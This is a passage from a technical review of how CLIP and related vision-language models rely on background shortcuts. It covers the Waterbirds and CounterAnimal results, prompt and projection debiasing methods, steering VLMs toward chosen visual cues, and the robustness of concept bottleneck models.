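| Ye and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 88.6% | 27.6% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | not given | 83.6% |

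Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 ranges from 27.6% to 83.6% without further training, most likely because the classes were worded differently. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that the template around the class name made little difference to one version of their method, but that more specific terms for the birds consistently raised its worst-group accuracy. A method's gain over a weak baseline may therefore be no larger than the gain from better class wording alone. For example, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' best result with ViT-L/14 is 83.5%, about the same as Rubinstein and colleagues' result with unmodified CLIP.

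### CounterAnimal and its critics

The images in the Waterbirds dataset are cut-outs of birds pasted onto scenery. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and Chen, 2024) instead uses real photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animal classes from ImageNet and has two sets of photographs. One set shows each animal in a usual setting, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other shows it in a less usual one, such as a polar bear on dirt.

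CLIP models with different architectures and training data all did worse on the unusual set. The same shortcuts had little effect on models trained on ImageNet, which suggests that CLIP relies on backgrounds at least as much as an ordinary classifier does. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective does not itself add robustness, though larger models and better training data helped.

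Two studies from 2025 question how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the objects in each photograph, replaced everything around the animal with grey, and enlarged the animal to fill the frame. For CLIP with ViT-L/14, this shrank the gap between the two sets from 15.0 to 8.5 points, whereas it should have closed the gap if backgrounds caused the whole drop. The researchers conclude that the photographs in the unusual set may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points.

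Their method used the correct label to choose which object to keep, but choosing without the label gave almost the same gap (8.8 points). Enlarging the animal also removes differences in size, so the 6.5 points that disappeared may not all be due to the background. The researchers repeated the test with AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline of the animal as an extra input. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

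Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at which parts of each image CLIP used. They grouped similar image patches into regions, blocked one region at a time inside the model, and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. If the important regions lay mostly outside the animal, they counted the error as background-driven.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the usual set and 46.6% of the unusual one. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the mistakes on the usual set and 7.26% on the unusual one, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each set. They therefore account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the sets' error rates. In around 60% of the mistakes, CLIP confused similar classes, such as labelling a jaguar a cheetah. The two sets also differ in pose and viewpoint. Agarwal and colleagues add that CLIP's accuracy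 helped determine which photographs went into which set, which would make CLIP look worse in a comparison with ImageNet models.

This count probably understates the effect of backgrounds. Suppose CLIP can barely distinguish a polar bear from a brown bear by its body and usually relies on snow. When a polar bear is on dirt, CLIP has to use the body and misclassifies it. Agarwal and colleagues' method would record a confusion between similar species, although CLIP would have been right with snow in the picture. Masking captures this help from the background, which may be why it attributes more of the gap to backgrounds.

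Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled dataset, COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of that loss may come from flaws in the edited images. They then varied size, viewpoint and orientation, and tested 18 CLIP variants. Changing the viewpoint caused many errors but few additional background-driven ones. Shrinking the object caused many errors, including many additional background-driven ones. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, it raised the background-driven share of errors from 14.0% to 38.2%.

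CLIP therefore does rely on backgrounds, but CounterAnimal's headline gap exaggerates how much. The reliance is strongest for small objects, so the most useful test of a method for removing the background would use birds that fill little of the frame.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest way to name a shortcut is to put it in the prompt. A user can write one text for each combination of class and background, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background", and choose the class named in the text that best matches the image. CLIP then no longer has to treat the background as evidence for a class. But mentioning the background evidently doesn't stop CLIP from using it. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests, these prompts raised worst-group accuracy only from 41.4% to 43.5% with ViT-B/32, and lowered it from 31.9% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14.

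Richer prompts help with some wrong matches more than others. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP for internal components that contributed unexpectedly strongly to an ImageNet class, and found over 220 failure cases. These involved ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text printed in the image, and visual shortcuts. Richer prompts made CLIP better at separating true members of a class from these distractors, especially those with printed text. CLIP was already more robust to visual shortcuts than a linear classifier, but it was particularly weak on ambiguous words and printed text.

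Ye and colleagues' method, SAGE, doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. It starts with 80 standard templates and, for each image, picks the one with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class similarity. Ye and colleagues reason that when a template makes CLIP rely on the background, the wrong class scores nearly as high as the right one. With two classes, however, this rule just picks the template that gives the most confident prediction, and a strong shortcut can make CLIP confident in the wrong class. The evidence for the rule is that templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which gender is a shortcut for blond hair.

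Ye and colleagues also ran useful controls. These are the Waterbirds results for ViT-B/32:

| Prompt | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 80.4% | 27.5% |
| One random template | 91.4% | 34.2% |
| Average of all 80 templates | 92.7% | 23.5% |
| SAGE | 92.3% | 46.0% |

A random template accounts for 11.0 of the 11.9 points that SAGE adds to average accuracy, and for 6.7 of the 18.5 points it adds to worst-group accuracy. The remaining 11.8 points of worst-group accuracy are a better estimate of what the selection rule contributes. Across five models, worst-group accuracy averaged 44.9% with SAGE and 40.1% with random templates, but random templates did better with one model, a ResNet-50.

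Averaging all 80 templates gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Prompt averaging explained most of the apparent gains from class descriptions on ordinary images, but here it made the shortcut problem worse. Anyone who averages many descriptors should therefore measure worst-group accuracy separately.

### Removing a direction from the image vector

A more direct approach edits the image vector. A user embeds "a photo of a water background" and "a photo of a land background", subtracts one text vector from the other, and scales the result to length 1. If v is this direction and h the image vector, then

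h′ = h − (vᵀh)v

removes the part of h that lies along v. This is called projection. The term vᵀh measures how watery the picture is, and after the subtraction every picture scores zero on that measure.

In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use this formula to compare ways of finding v from labelled example images rather than text. They point out that erasing a direction can also do harm on images without the unwanted feature, which they call collateral damage. In their tests, even the direction that best separated images with and without a feature caused some collateral damage.

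An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the damage arises. The first coordinate represents the bird's anatomy and the second the scenery. The text vector for "waterbird" is (0.8, 0.6), because the word is associated with both, and the vector for "landbird" is (−0.8, −0.6). CLIP classifies an image as "waterbird" if the image's vector has a positive dot product with the waterbird vector.

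| Image | Vector | Original score | Project out (0, 1) | Project out (0.6, 0.8) | Shift along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a lake | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.10 (wrong) | 0.06 |
| Gull in a forest | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.35 (wrong) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Sparrow on a lake | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Sparrow in a forest | (−0.28, −0.96) | −0.80 | −0.22 | 0.10 (wrong) | −0.06 |

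CLIP initially classifies by the scenery. If the text gives exactly the scenery direction, (0, 1), projecting out that direction corrects both errors. For the gull in the forest, vᵀh is −0.96, so h′ is (0.28, 0) and the score is 0.8 × 0.28 ≈ 0.22.

But phrases about water are probably also associated with ducks, so the direction from the text may be something like (0.6, 0.8). Projecting this out still corrects the prediction for the gull in the forest, but it removes some of the information about anatomy along with the water, so the gull on the lake is now classified as a landbird.

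The last column shows an alternative called translation. It first determines which background an image has, and then moves all images with that background by the same amount along v:

h′ = h + λₐv.

Here a is the background, and λₐ is chosen so that images with that background average zero along v. In the example, vᵀh is 0.94 for the gull on the lake and 0.60 for the sparrow on the lake. Their average is 0.77, so both move by −0.77 along v. This keeps the difference between them along v, which projection would erase, and all four birds are classified correctly.

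This works only with a suitable estimate of the shift. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the pictures with a water background show waterbirds. If 85% of the lake pictures in the example showed gulls, the average would be 0.89, and the larger shift would again make the model classify the gull on the lake as a landbird.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses a related method that estimates how much the background alone contributes to a class's score and subtracts that amount, without having to choose a direction. The method also tries to preserve cases where object and context are informative together. The paper reports better average and worst-group accuracy without retraining.

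### Five methods on one encoder

RoboShot, a method by Dyah Adila and co-authors, prompts a language model to list features that are helpful or harmful for a task. It then uses projection to remove the harmful directions from the image vector and strengthen the helpful ones. The user doesn't have to know the shortcut, as long as the language model's list of harmful features includes it.

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that this makes results sensitive to the language model's output. Their method, TIE, uses translation and requires the user to name the shortcut and supply the background of every test image. A variant, TIE*, uses CLIP to infer the background from text prompts. Both versions need additional images to estimate the size of the translation.

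Zhao and colleagues instead split CLIP's image vectors into 50 concepts, rotated so that each image depends strongly on only a few. They match the concepts with text about birds or backgrounds, drop the background ones, and rebuild the vectors from the rest. This resembles deleting a concept from a concept bottleneck model, but the concepts come from the vectors rather than from a written list.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' density-aware translation (DAT) changes the score instead of the vector. It compares each test image with reference images from the four groups, and lowers a group's score if the image lies in a sparse region relative to that group's examples:

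new score = similarity / (D + ε)^λ.

D measures this sparsity, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the correction. DAT needs reference images labelled with both class and background. A version called DAT* infers the background from text but still uses class labels.

These are the results on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32. Because the baselines differ, the change within a row is more informative than the final score.

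| Method | Tested by | Average | Worst group | Must the user know the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 68.5% → 71.9% | 41.4% → 54.4% | No, a language model guesses it |
| RoboShot | Ye and colleagues | 80.4% → 74.2% | 27.5% → 39.3% | No, a language model guesses it |
| TIE | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 68.5% → 79.8% | 41.4% → 71.4% | Yes, and label it in every test image |
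| TIE* | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 68.5% → 76.9% | 41.4% → 61.2% | Yes |
| TIE* | Ye and colleagues | 80.4% → 86.3% | 27.5% → 55.8% | Yes |
| SAGE | Ye and colleagues | 80.4% → 92.3% | 27.5% → 46.0% | No |
| Concept removal | Zhao and colleagues | 84.8% → 89.6% | 38.1% → 60.7% | Yes |
| DAT | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 68.5% → 80.4% | 41.4% → 75.1% | Yes, and label it in the reference images |
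| DAT* | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 68.5% → 82.3% | 41.4% → 64.0% | Yes |

All the methods raised worst-group accuracy by far more than sampling error, and the largest gains came from the methods given the most information about the shortcut. With this encoder, only RoboShot lowered average accuracy, and only in Ye and colleagues' test. With ViT-L/14, RoboShot lowered it by 19.3 points in one paper and 8.8 in the other. TIE* lowered it by 4.7 and 1.0 points, while TIE, SAGE and DAT did not lower it. Zhao and colleagues give no Waterbirds result for ViT-L/14.

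A good control for concept removal was to rebuild the vectors from all 50 concepts. This gave 85.5% average accuracy and 39.0% worst-group accuracy, almost the same as the original vectors, so the gain comes from dropping concepts and not from compressing the vectors. Dropping the same number of random concepts would have tested whether the choice of concepts matters. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and rebuilding without dropping any concepts reached 74.9%.

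Much of DAT's lead comes from labelled images. It uses 56 reference images for each of the four groups, which for waterbirds on land is every image in the training set. It also sets λ to 10 on Waterbirds, so if D is 10% larger for one group than for another, that group's score shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). CLIP's similarities for the two classes usually differ by only a few percent, so the reference images can easily outweigh the text. An ordinary classifier fitted to the same 224 images would be a fairer baseline than zero-shot CLIP. With ViT-B/32 on CelebA, DAT lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 78.5%.

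For someone who already knows the shortcut, TIE* and concept removal look like the best methods that need no labelled images from the task, with gains of 20 to 28 points. But more specific class names and several templates are worth trying first, since they take almost no effort and may remove much of the problem.

Another option is to remove the background. Rubinstein and colleagues masked it and raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 86.8%, and to 96.0% when they also used the correct label to help choose which object to keep. Finding the right object was the limiting step, and a text prompt could perhaps help with that.

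### Telling a chat model which cue to use

A user can tell a chat model that accepts images to "judge the bird and ignore the background", which should make all this unnecessary if the model follows the instruction. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested how well current open models follow such instructions in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026).

They made images in which different cues point to different objects. One image might show a cat on the left and a clock on the right, so that the answer reveals which side the observer relied on. There were seven such conflicts:

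- the left half against the right half
- the top half against the bottom half
- an object in front against one partly hidden behind it
- the red, green and blue colour channels, each carrying a different object
- coarse structure against fine detail
- amplitude against phase, the two parts of an image's frequency spectrum (amplitude records how strong each pattern of light and dark is, and phase records where it lies)
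- a pictured object against a different object's name written across it

Gavrikov and colleagues collected ten human answers per image, from 54,122 people in total. They asked models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families the same neutral question, "Which option best describes the image?", and then told four of the models which cue to use. Observers chose from 16 classes. A cue's score is the share of answers that named its object, among those that named any object in the image.

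To give the instructions a fair chance, the researchers had another language model, GPT-6 Luna, revise the wording for each model and cue. They chose the best version on one set of 16 classes and tested it on another. The table shows the human average and the range across models:

| Cue | People, neutral question | Four models, neutral question | Four models, told to use the cue | Two models, learned tokens |
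|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 51.2% | 47.2–72.2% | 99.8–100% | 98.5–98.8% |
| Pictured object | 67.5% | 56.7–93.4% | 96.5–99.0% | 99.6% |
| Written word | 32.5% | 6.6–43.3% | 98.5–99.6% | 97.7–98.4% |
| Object in front | 59.5% | 51.9–55.3% | 54.6–75.7% | 98.3–99.3% |
| Object behind | 40.5% | 44.7–48.1% | 53.5–68.1% | 96.9–97.3% |
| Coarse structure | 79.5% | 42.1–60.4% | 56.5–67.5% | 98.8–99.3% |
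| Fine detail | 20.5% | 39.6–57.9% | 47.9–66.7% | 87.4–98.7% |
| Green channel | 71.2% | 47.1–60.9% | 48.8–64.0% | 67.1–86.2% |
| Amplitude | 2.6% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.2–3.5% | 0.1–0.8% |

Without instructions, the models differed from people and from each other. People strongly preferred coarse structure, and no model preferred it nearly as much, which fits Wolff and colleagues' finding that blurring images makes models' errors more human-like. But the models shared people's preference for the object in front, for phase, and for green over red and blue. Model size made a consistent difference only for written words, where the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object 29.4% of the time and the largest 96.5%.

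Instructions worked almost perfectly for position and for written words. Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 6.6% of the time by default and 98.7% when told to. Telling a model to ignore printed text is therefore a practical fix for a shortcut that has long been a problem for CLIP.

Instructions about foreground and background worked only partly. When told to use the object in front, Gemma-4-12B named it in 75.7% of valid answers, up from 51.9%, but still named the object it should have ignored in the remaining quarter. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 52.9% to 68.4%, while Gemma-4-E4B and InternVL3.5-8B hardly changed. Larger Qwen3.5 models were easier to steer on average across the cues, so still larger models may do better.

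Showing the models five solved examples instead of an instruction hardly helped. Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom half 95% of the time, whether the examples were meant to favour the bottom or the top. The models often identified the pattern without applying it. When asked to explain examples in which the written word was the right answer, they stated that rule 74% to 100% of the time but chose the word in only 3% to 35% of their answers.

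Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to steer two models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with learned vectors instead of words. They added 32 of these vectors, called steering tokens, to the image patches inside the vision encoder and trained only the tokens, with a separate set for each cue. The tokens reached 87% to 99% on foreground, background, coarse structure and fine detail, while the best instructions for the same models reached at most 68%. They helped much less with colour and not at all with amplitude. The comparison somewhat favours the tokens, because they were trained on many thousands of images, while the search for a good instruction used at most 1,024.

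### Why some instructions fail

The researchers' explanation is that an instruction can only select information that reaches the language model. To test this, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer of the models to identify which object each cue shows from the model's internal image vectors. Its best accuracy was 96% to 99% for the two kinds of position and for objects and written words, the cues that instructions controlled. It was at most 86% for foreground and background, 72% for coarse and fine detail, 62% for amplitude and phase, and 49% for the colour channels.

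If the encoder's output contains little information about which object was behind, rewording the prompt cannot recover it. Steering tokens can help because they change what the encoder computes from the image.

This probably explains the failures with colour and amplitude. It is less convincing for foreground and background, because probes reached up to 86% accuracy, so the models had a lot of information available that they didn't use. The tokens also don't prove that the encoder is the bottleneck, since they pass through it into the language model and affect that too. Training vectors for the language model alone would separate the two effects. Gemma-4-12B, which followed foreground instructions best, has no separate vision encoder.

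People saw only the neutral question, so the study can't compare how well people and models follow an instruction to use one cue. Most people could presumably name the object behind if asked.

The "background" in these images was a second object on a white canvas rather than a scene such as a lake or forest. A model asked about a gull in a forest doesn't have to choose between two nameable objects, and the forest may influence it in a less obvious way. Someone who relies on "ignore the background" in a prompt should therefore measure accuracy for waterbirds on water and on land, with and without the instruction, and check that the instruction narrows the gap between water and land.

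## Concept bottleneck models under distribution shift

Menon and Vondrick's method averages its descriptor scores, so every descriptor counts equally. A concept bottleneck model instead learns from labelled images how much each named concept should count for each class. In principle, this lets a developer spot and remove shortcuts, for example by deleting "lake" after finding that it counts towards "waterbird". How well this works in practice depends largely on where the concept scores come from.

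### From image to concepts to class

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of scores c, one per concept, and a class predictor f turns those scores into a class:

c = g(x), predicted class = f(c).

The class predictor is usually linear, so it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a model sorts waterbirds from landbirds using three concepts, and a positive total means waterbird. The scores below are invented and are in standard deviations from the training average.

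| Concept | Weight | Gull on a lake: score | Contribution | Gull in a forest: score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "webbed feet" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "cone-shaped bill" | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| "lake" | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Total | | | 3.2 | | −0.9 |

The model gets the gull on the lake right but gives the gull in the forest only a 29% probability of being a waterbird, because the missing lake outweighs the feet and bill. Setting the weight of "lake" to zero changes the total to 1.2 and the probability to 77%.

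Reading the weights exposes this kind of error, but not an error in the scores. If the score for "webbed feet" partly reflects the water around the feet, it might fall to −0.6 in the forest. The total without "lake" would then be −0.2, and the model would still choose landbird even though the remaining weights look sensible. The concept list can also be incomplete, and then the model picks wrong classes even after a person corrects every score.

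### Concepts labelled by people

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottlenecks for the 200 bird species in the collection that also supplied the birds for Waterbirds. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts had marked features such as wing colour and beak shape in each photograph, and they sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", all crows got that label. They kept the 112 features that applied to at least ten species.

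They trained the models in three ways. In an independent bottleneck, the class predictor learns from the human concept labels. In a sequential one, it learns from the scores of a concept predictor that has already finished training. In a joint one, both parts train together to minimize

class loss + λ × concept loss.

A small λ lets the scores stop matching the concepts they are named after when that helps classification. This is one way leakage can arise. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that leakage can occur even when concept and class accuracy are high.

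To test whether a bottleneck reduces reliance on the background, Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, with one randomly chosen type for each species. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, so robins might all appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. This dataset, TravelingBirds, is harsher than Waterbirds because every training image of a species has the same type of background. The table shows the share of birds that each model misclassified. The models in the two columns were trained on different images, so the columns don't compare the same model before and after the backgrounds changed.

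| Model | Ordinary photographs | Backgrounds changed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks were less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their error rate was 13 to 14.5 percentage points lower when the backgrounds changed. This was the best early evidence that naming features can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, though the bottlenecks still misclassified about half of the birds. On the changed backgrounds, they got about 7% of concept predictions wrong, or roughly eight of the 112 per bird, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs.

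Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Each species appears in only one kind of place during training, but black wings appear in many, so the background is a poor guide to wing colour. This explanation doesn't depend entirely on what the concepts mean, because grouping species at random would also spread each label over many places, although a network might find such groups harder to learn. A control with random groups would show how much of the gain comes from the concepts' content.

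The gain could also come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On ordinary photographs, Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict both the concepts and the species, without requiring it to base the species prediction on the concepts. It had the lowest error rate of all (16.2%), but the background test left out this network and compared only bottlenecks with the standard network.

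The result also depends on human labels. People labeled the bird in each photograph, so a label like "black wings" was correct whatever the background, and the concept predictor was trained on those labels. A concept that exists only as text has no such labels. CLIP's similarity score between the image and the phrase takes their place, and that score may already depend on the background. Koh and colleagues' result therefore doesn't establish that bottlenecks built from class descriptions resist a change of background.

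### Concepts written as text

Labelling concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, so later methods take the concepts from a database or a language model and use CLIP to score how well each one matches an image.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a bottleneck to a network that has already finished training. They represent each concept by a vector v, which they get either from example images with and without the concept or by encoding a phrase such as "stripes" with CLIP. For an image vector h, the concept's score is

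(h · v) / ‖v‖².

The phrases come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that lists, for example, whiskers and sharp claws for "cat". On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model reached 70.1% accuracy, a bottleneck with text concepts 60.0%, and one with concepts from example images 52.0%. A hybrid version adds a second classifier that works directly on the image vector and corrects the bottleneck's answer. It raised accuracy with text concepts to 69.1%, but the second classifier can also use a shortcut that inspecting the concepts would not reveal.

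In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the concepts. One prompt requested the most important features for recognizing a class, another its broader categories, and a third the things most commonly seen around it. Good answers to the third prompt can easily be shortcuts, such as lakes and reeds for "duck". They left it out for bird species but used it for general photographs. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, and phrases that were too similar to a class name or matched none of the training images well. A new layer was trained to imitate CLIP's scores for the remaining concepts, and the class predictor was limited to 25 to 35 of them per class. Accuracy was 74.3% on birds and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% and 76.1% for the original networks.

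*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which uses longer text. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and another language model splits them into short phrases. LaBo removes class names from the phrases and selects a varied set of phrases that each match the training images of only a few classes. A phrase that describes a shortcut can easily meet this criterion. For example, "lake" would separate the two classes very well in the Waterbirds training set.

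Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, while a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors reached 51.7%. The two were about equal with four images per class, and with all the images the probe led by 87.4% to 85.7%. Text therefore helped when labelled images were scarce. But because the probe used no text, this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the content of the descriptions or from the general benefit of starting with CLIP's text encoder. Running LaBo with random phrases would help to separate the two.

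| Method | Source of the concepts | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | People | A network trained on human labels |
| Post-hoc | ConceptNet or example images | Projection onto a concept vector |
| Label-free | GPT-3 | A layer trained to imitate CLIP |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | CLIP similarity |

Label-free bottlenecks and LaBo both remove the class names that Menon and Vondrick keep. CLIP was very poor at recognizing birds from descriptors without names, but these bottlenecks classify birds well because they learn their weights from labelled images. A concept can therefore be useful to the class predictor even if its score doesn't track what the phrase describes.

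### Noise, blur and missing pixels

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested three bottlenecks that use the same CLIP encoder. Two of them, the label-free and post-hoc designs, use text concepts. The third, DCBM, takes its concepts from clusters of image crops and serves as a comparison without text. All three were trained on clean images, either from ImageNet or from the bird collection, and stayed fixed during the test.

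The researchers then corrupted the test images in ten ways. Four were standard corruptions (motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog). The other six imitated faulty sensors or transmission, with dead pixels, missing lines or a masked patch, for example. They ran each image through the models once clean and once corrupted, and compared the results at every stage. These are averages over the ten corruptions at the harshest of five levels:

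| Model and dataset | Cosine between clean and corrupted image vectors | Images whose top concept changed | Rank correlation of all concepts | Accuracy, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 0.41 | 70% → 27% |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 0.48 | 75% → 35% |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 0.48 | 72% → 32% |
| DCBM, birds | 0.73 | 100% | 0.20 | 76% → 16% |
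| Label-free, birds | 0.73 | 94% | 0.44 | 75% → 23% |
| Post-hoc, birds | 0.73 | 89% | 0.49 | 78% → 29% |

After corruption, the image vectors stayed fairly similar, but the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 100% of images. On ImageNet, the top five concepts before and after corruption overlapped by only 8% to 16%. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the most, to between 3% and 9%.

No rank correlation was above 0.49, where 1 would mean that the order of the concepts had not changed. The disruption therefore went well beyond swaps between similar concepts, which can change the top concept harmlessly because many of the 4,589 concepts in the bank have similar meanings.

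DCBM's concept scores are nearly equal, so standardizing them magnifies tiny differences. In one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, random missing pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The score fell from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the model changed its answer to American egret. Monitoring the overall size of DCBM's concept scores would not have detected such failures, because that size changed by less than 0.1% even at the harshest corruption level. The model still gives a plausible list of concepts for its wrong answer, so a user who sees only the corrupted image has little reason to suspect an error.

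Zhang and colleagues also compared the bottlenecks with zero-shot CLIP and with a linear probe on the same image vectors. The corrupted results here are for the middle level of severity:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Label-free | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
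| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% | 41.0% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |

The linear probe beat every bottleneck on clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet, the probe and the two text-based bottlenecks each lost 22 to 23 points under corruption. On birds, the probe lost 22 points, the post-hoc model 27 and the label-free model 35.

The probe uses no concepts, so its losses must come from the image vectors. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, a considerable change. Zhang and colleagues accept that part of the damage happens in the encoder, but their measurements don't determine how much each stage contributes.

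Some algebra helps explain why text concepts gave no protection. If the rows of a matrix C are the concept vectors, the scores for an image vector h are Ch, and a linear class predictor with weights W computes

W(Ch) = (WC)h.

Apart from constants, the bottleneck is therefore a linear classifier on h, just like the probe. CLIP's vectors here have 512 dimensions, so with 4,589 varied concepts, some choice of W can reproduce any linear classifier on h, including one that relies on a shortcut. Random phrases could do the same if their vectors were varied enough. The main restriction on the model is the limit on how many concepts each class may use, and the concepts' names add no further restriction.

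### Keeping only stable concepts

Corruption affected some concepts much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measured each concept's shift, which is the average absolute change in its score when they corrupt an image. They dropped the concepts that shifted most and retrained only the class predictor, still on clean images. This raised accuracy on corrupted images:

| Model | ImageNet | Birds |
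|---|---|---|
| DCBM | +1.3 points | +9.5 points |
| Label-free | +1.1 points | +3.2 points |
| Post-hoc | +0.7 points | +1.8 points |

Pruning lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on birds, which lost 1.6. Random subsets of the same size always did worse than the full set, so the gain comes from the choice of concepts, not from having fewer. Leaving one type of corruption out when measuring the shifts gave similar results, which suggests that the method doesn't require knowing the exact corruption in advance. But every pruned model remained less accurate than the linear probe, and DCBM, whose concepts aren't text, gained by far the most.

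Corruption is also a different shift from a broken shortcut. Noise makes the whole picture harder to read but leaves the gull on its lake, whereas moving the gull to a forest makes the background misleading in a clear picture. Choosing stable concepts could even strengthen a shortcut, because a lake fills much of the image and may survive noise better than a bird's feet. DCBM's most stable concepts were in fact large crops of whole objects, and its least stable ones were small, thin slivers.

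The same procedure could work for backgrounds. A developer could paste each training bird onto water and onto land, then drop the concepts whose scores change most between the two images, including any whose names seem unrelated to the background.

### Deleting a shortcut concept

If the shortcut has its own concept, the simplest correction is to set that concept's weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by which objects appear together. In one of their ten scenarios, every training image of a table also contained a dog, but the test images of tables did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, without using any new images. The concept vectors here came from example images, not from text.

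Averaged over the scenarios, deletion raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Increasing the class's remaining weights to make up for the deleted one raised it to 75.0%. Without this rescaling, a class that loses a large weight may get lower totals than its competitors on every image. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting reached 85.9%, so deletion with rescaling achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning. Deletion with rescaling helped the hybrid version less (65.7% to 71.3%), presumably because some information about the dog still reached the answer through the bypass.

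In a second experiment, 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners chose which concepts to delete, this time from bottlenecks with CLIP text concepts. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy or the shortcut. They took 34 seconds per model on average and deleted three or four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. This is good evidence that people can use concept names to find a shortcut. But the figures cover only the affected class, so they don't include any errors the deletions caused in other classes.

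Later results show how deletion can go wrong. In June 2026, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, repeated the MetaShift experiment with sparser models, which used about ten concepts per class. They compared a linear class predictor with a non-linear one that learns a curve for each concept, so that a score can stop mattering once it passes a threshold. In one case, the training images of beds mostly contained cats and the test images contained dogs:

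| Accuracy | Linear, before | Linear, "cat" deleted | Non-linear, before | Non-linear, "cat" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| All five classes | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

After the deletion, the linear model didn't recognize a single bed. Bénard and colleagues conclude that it had relied entirely on the cat. But part of the collapse may have occurred because they deleted the weight without increasing the others. The remaining concepts could still contain some information about beds but contribute too little for "bed" to outscore the other classes.

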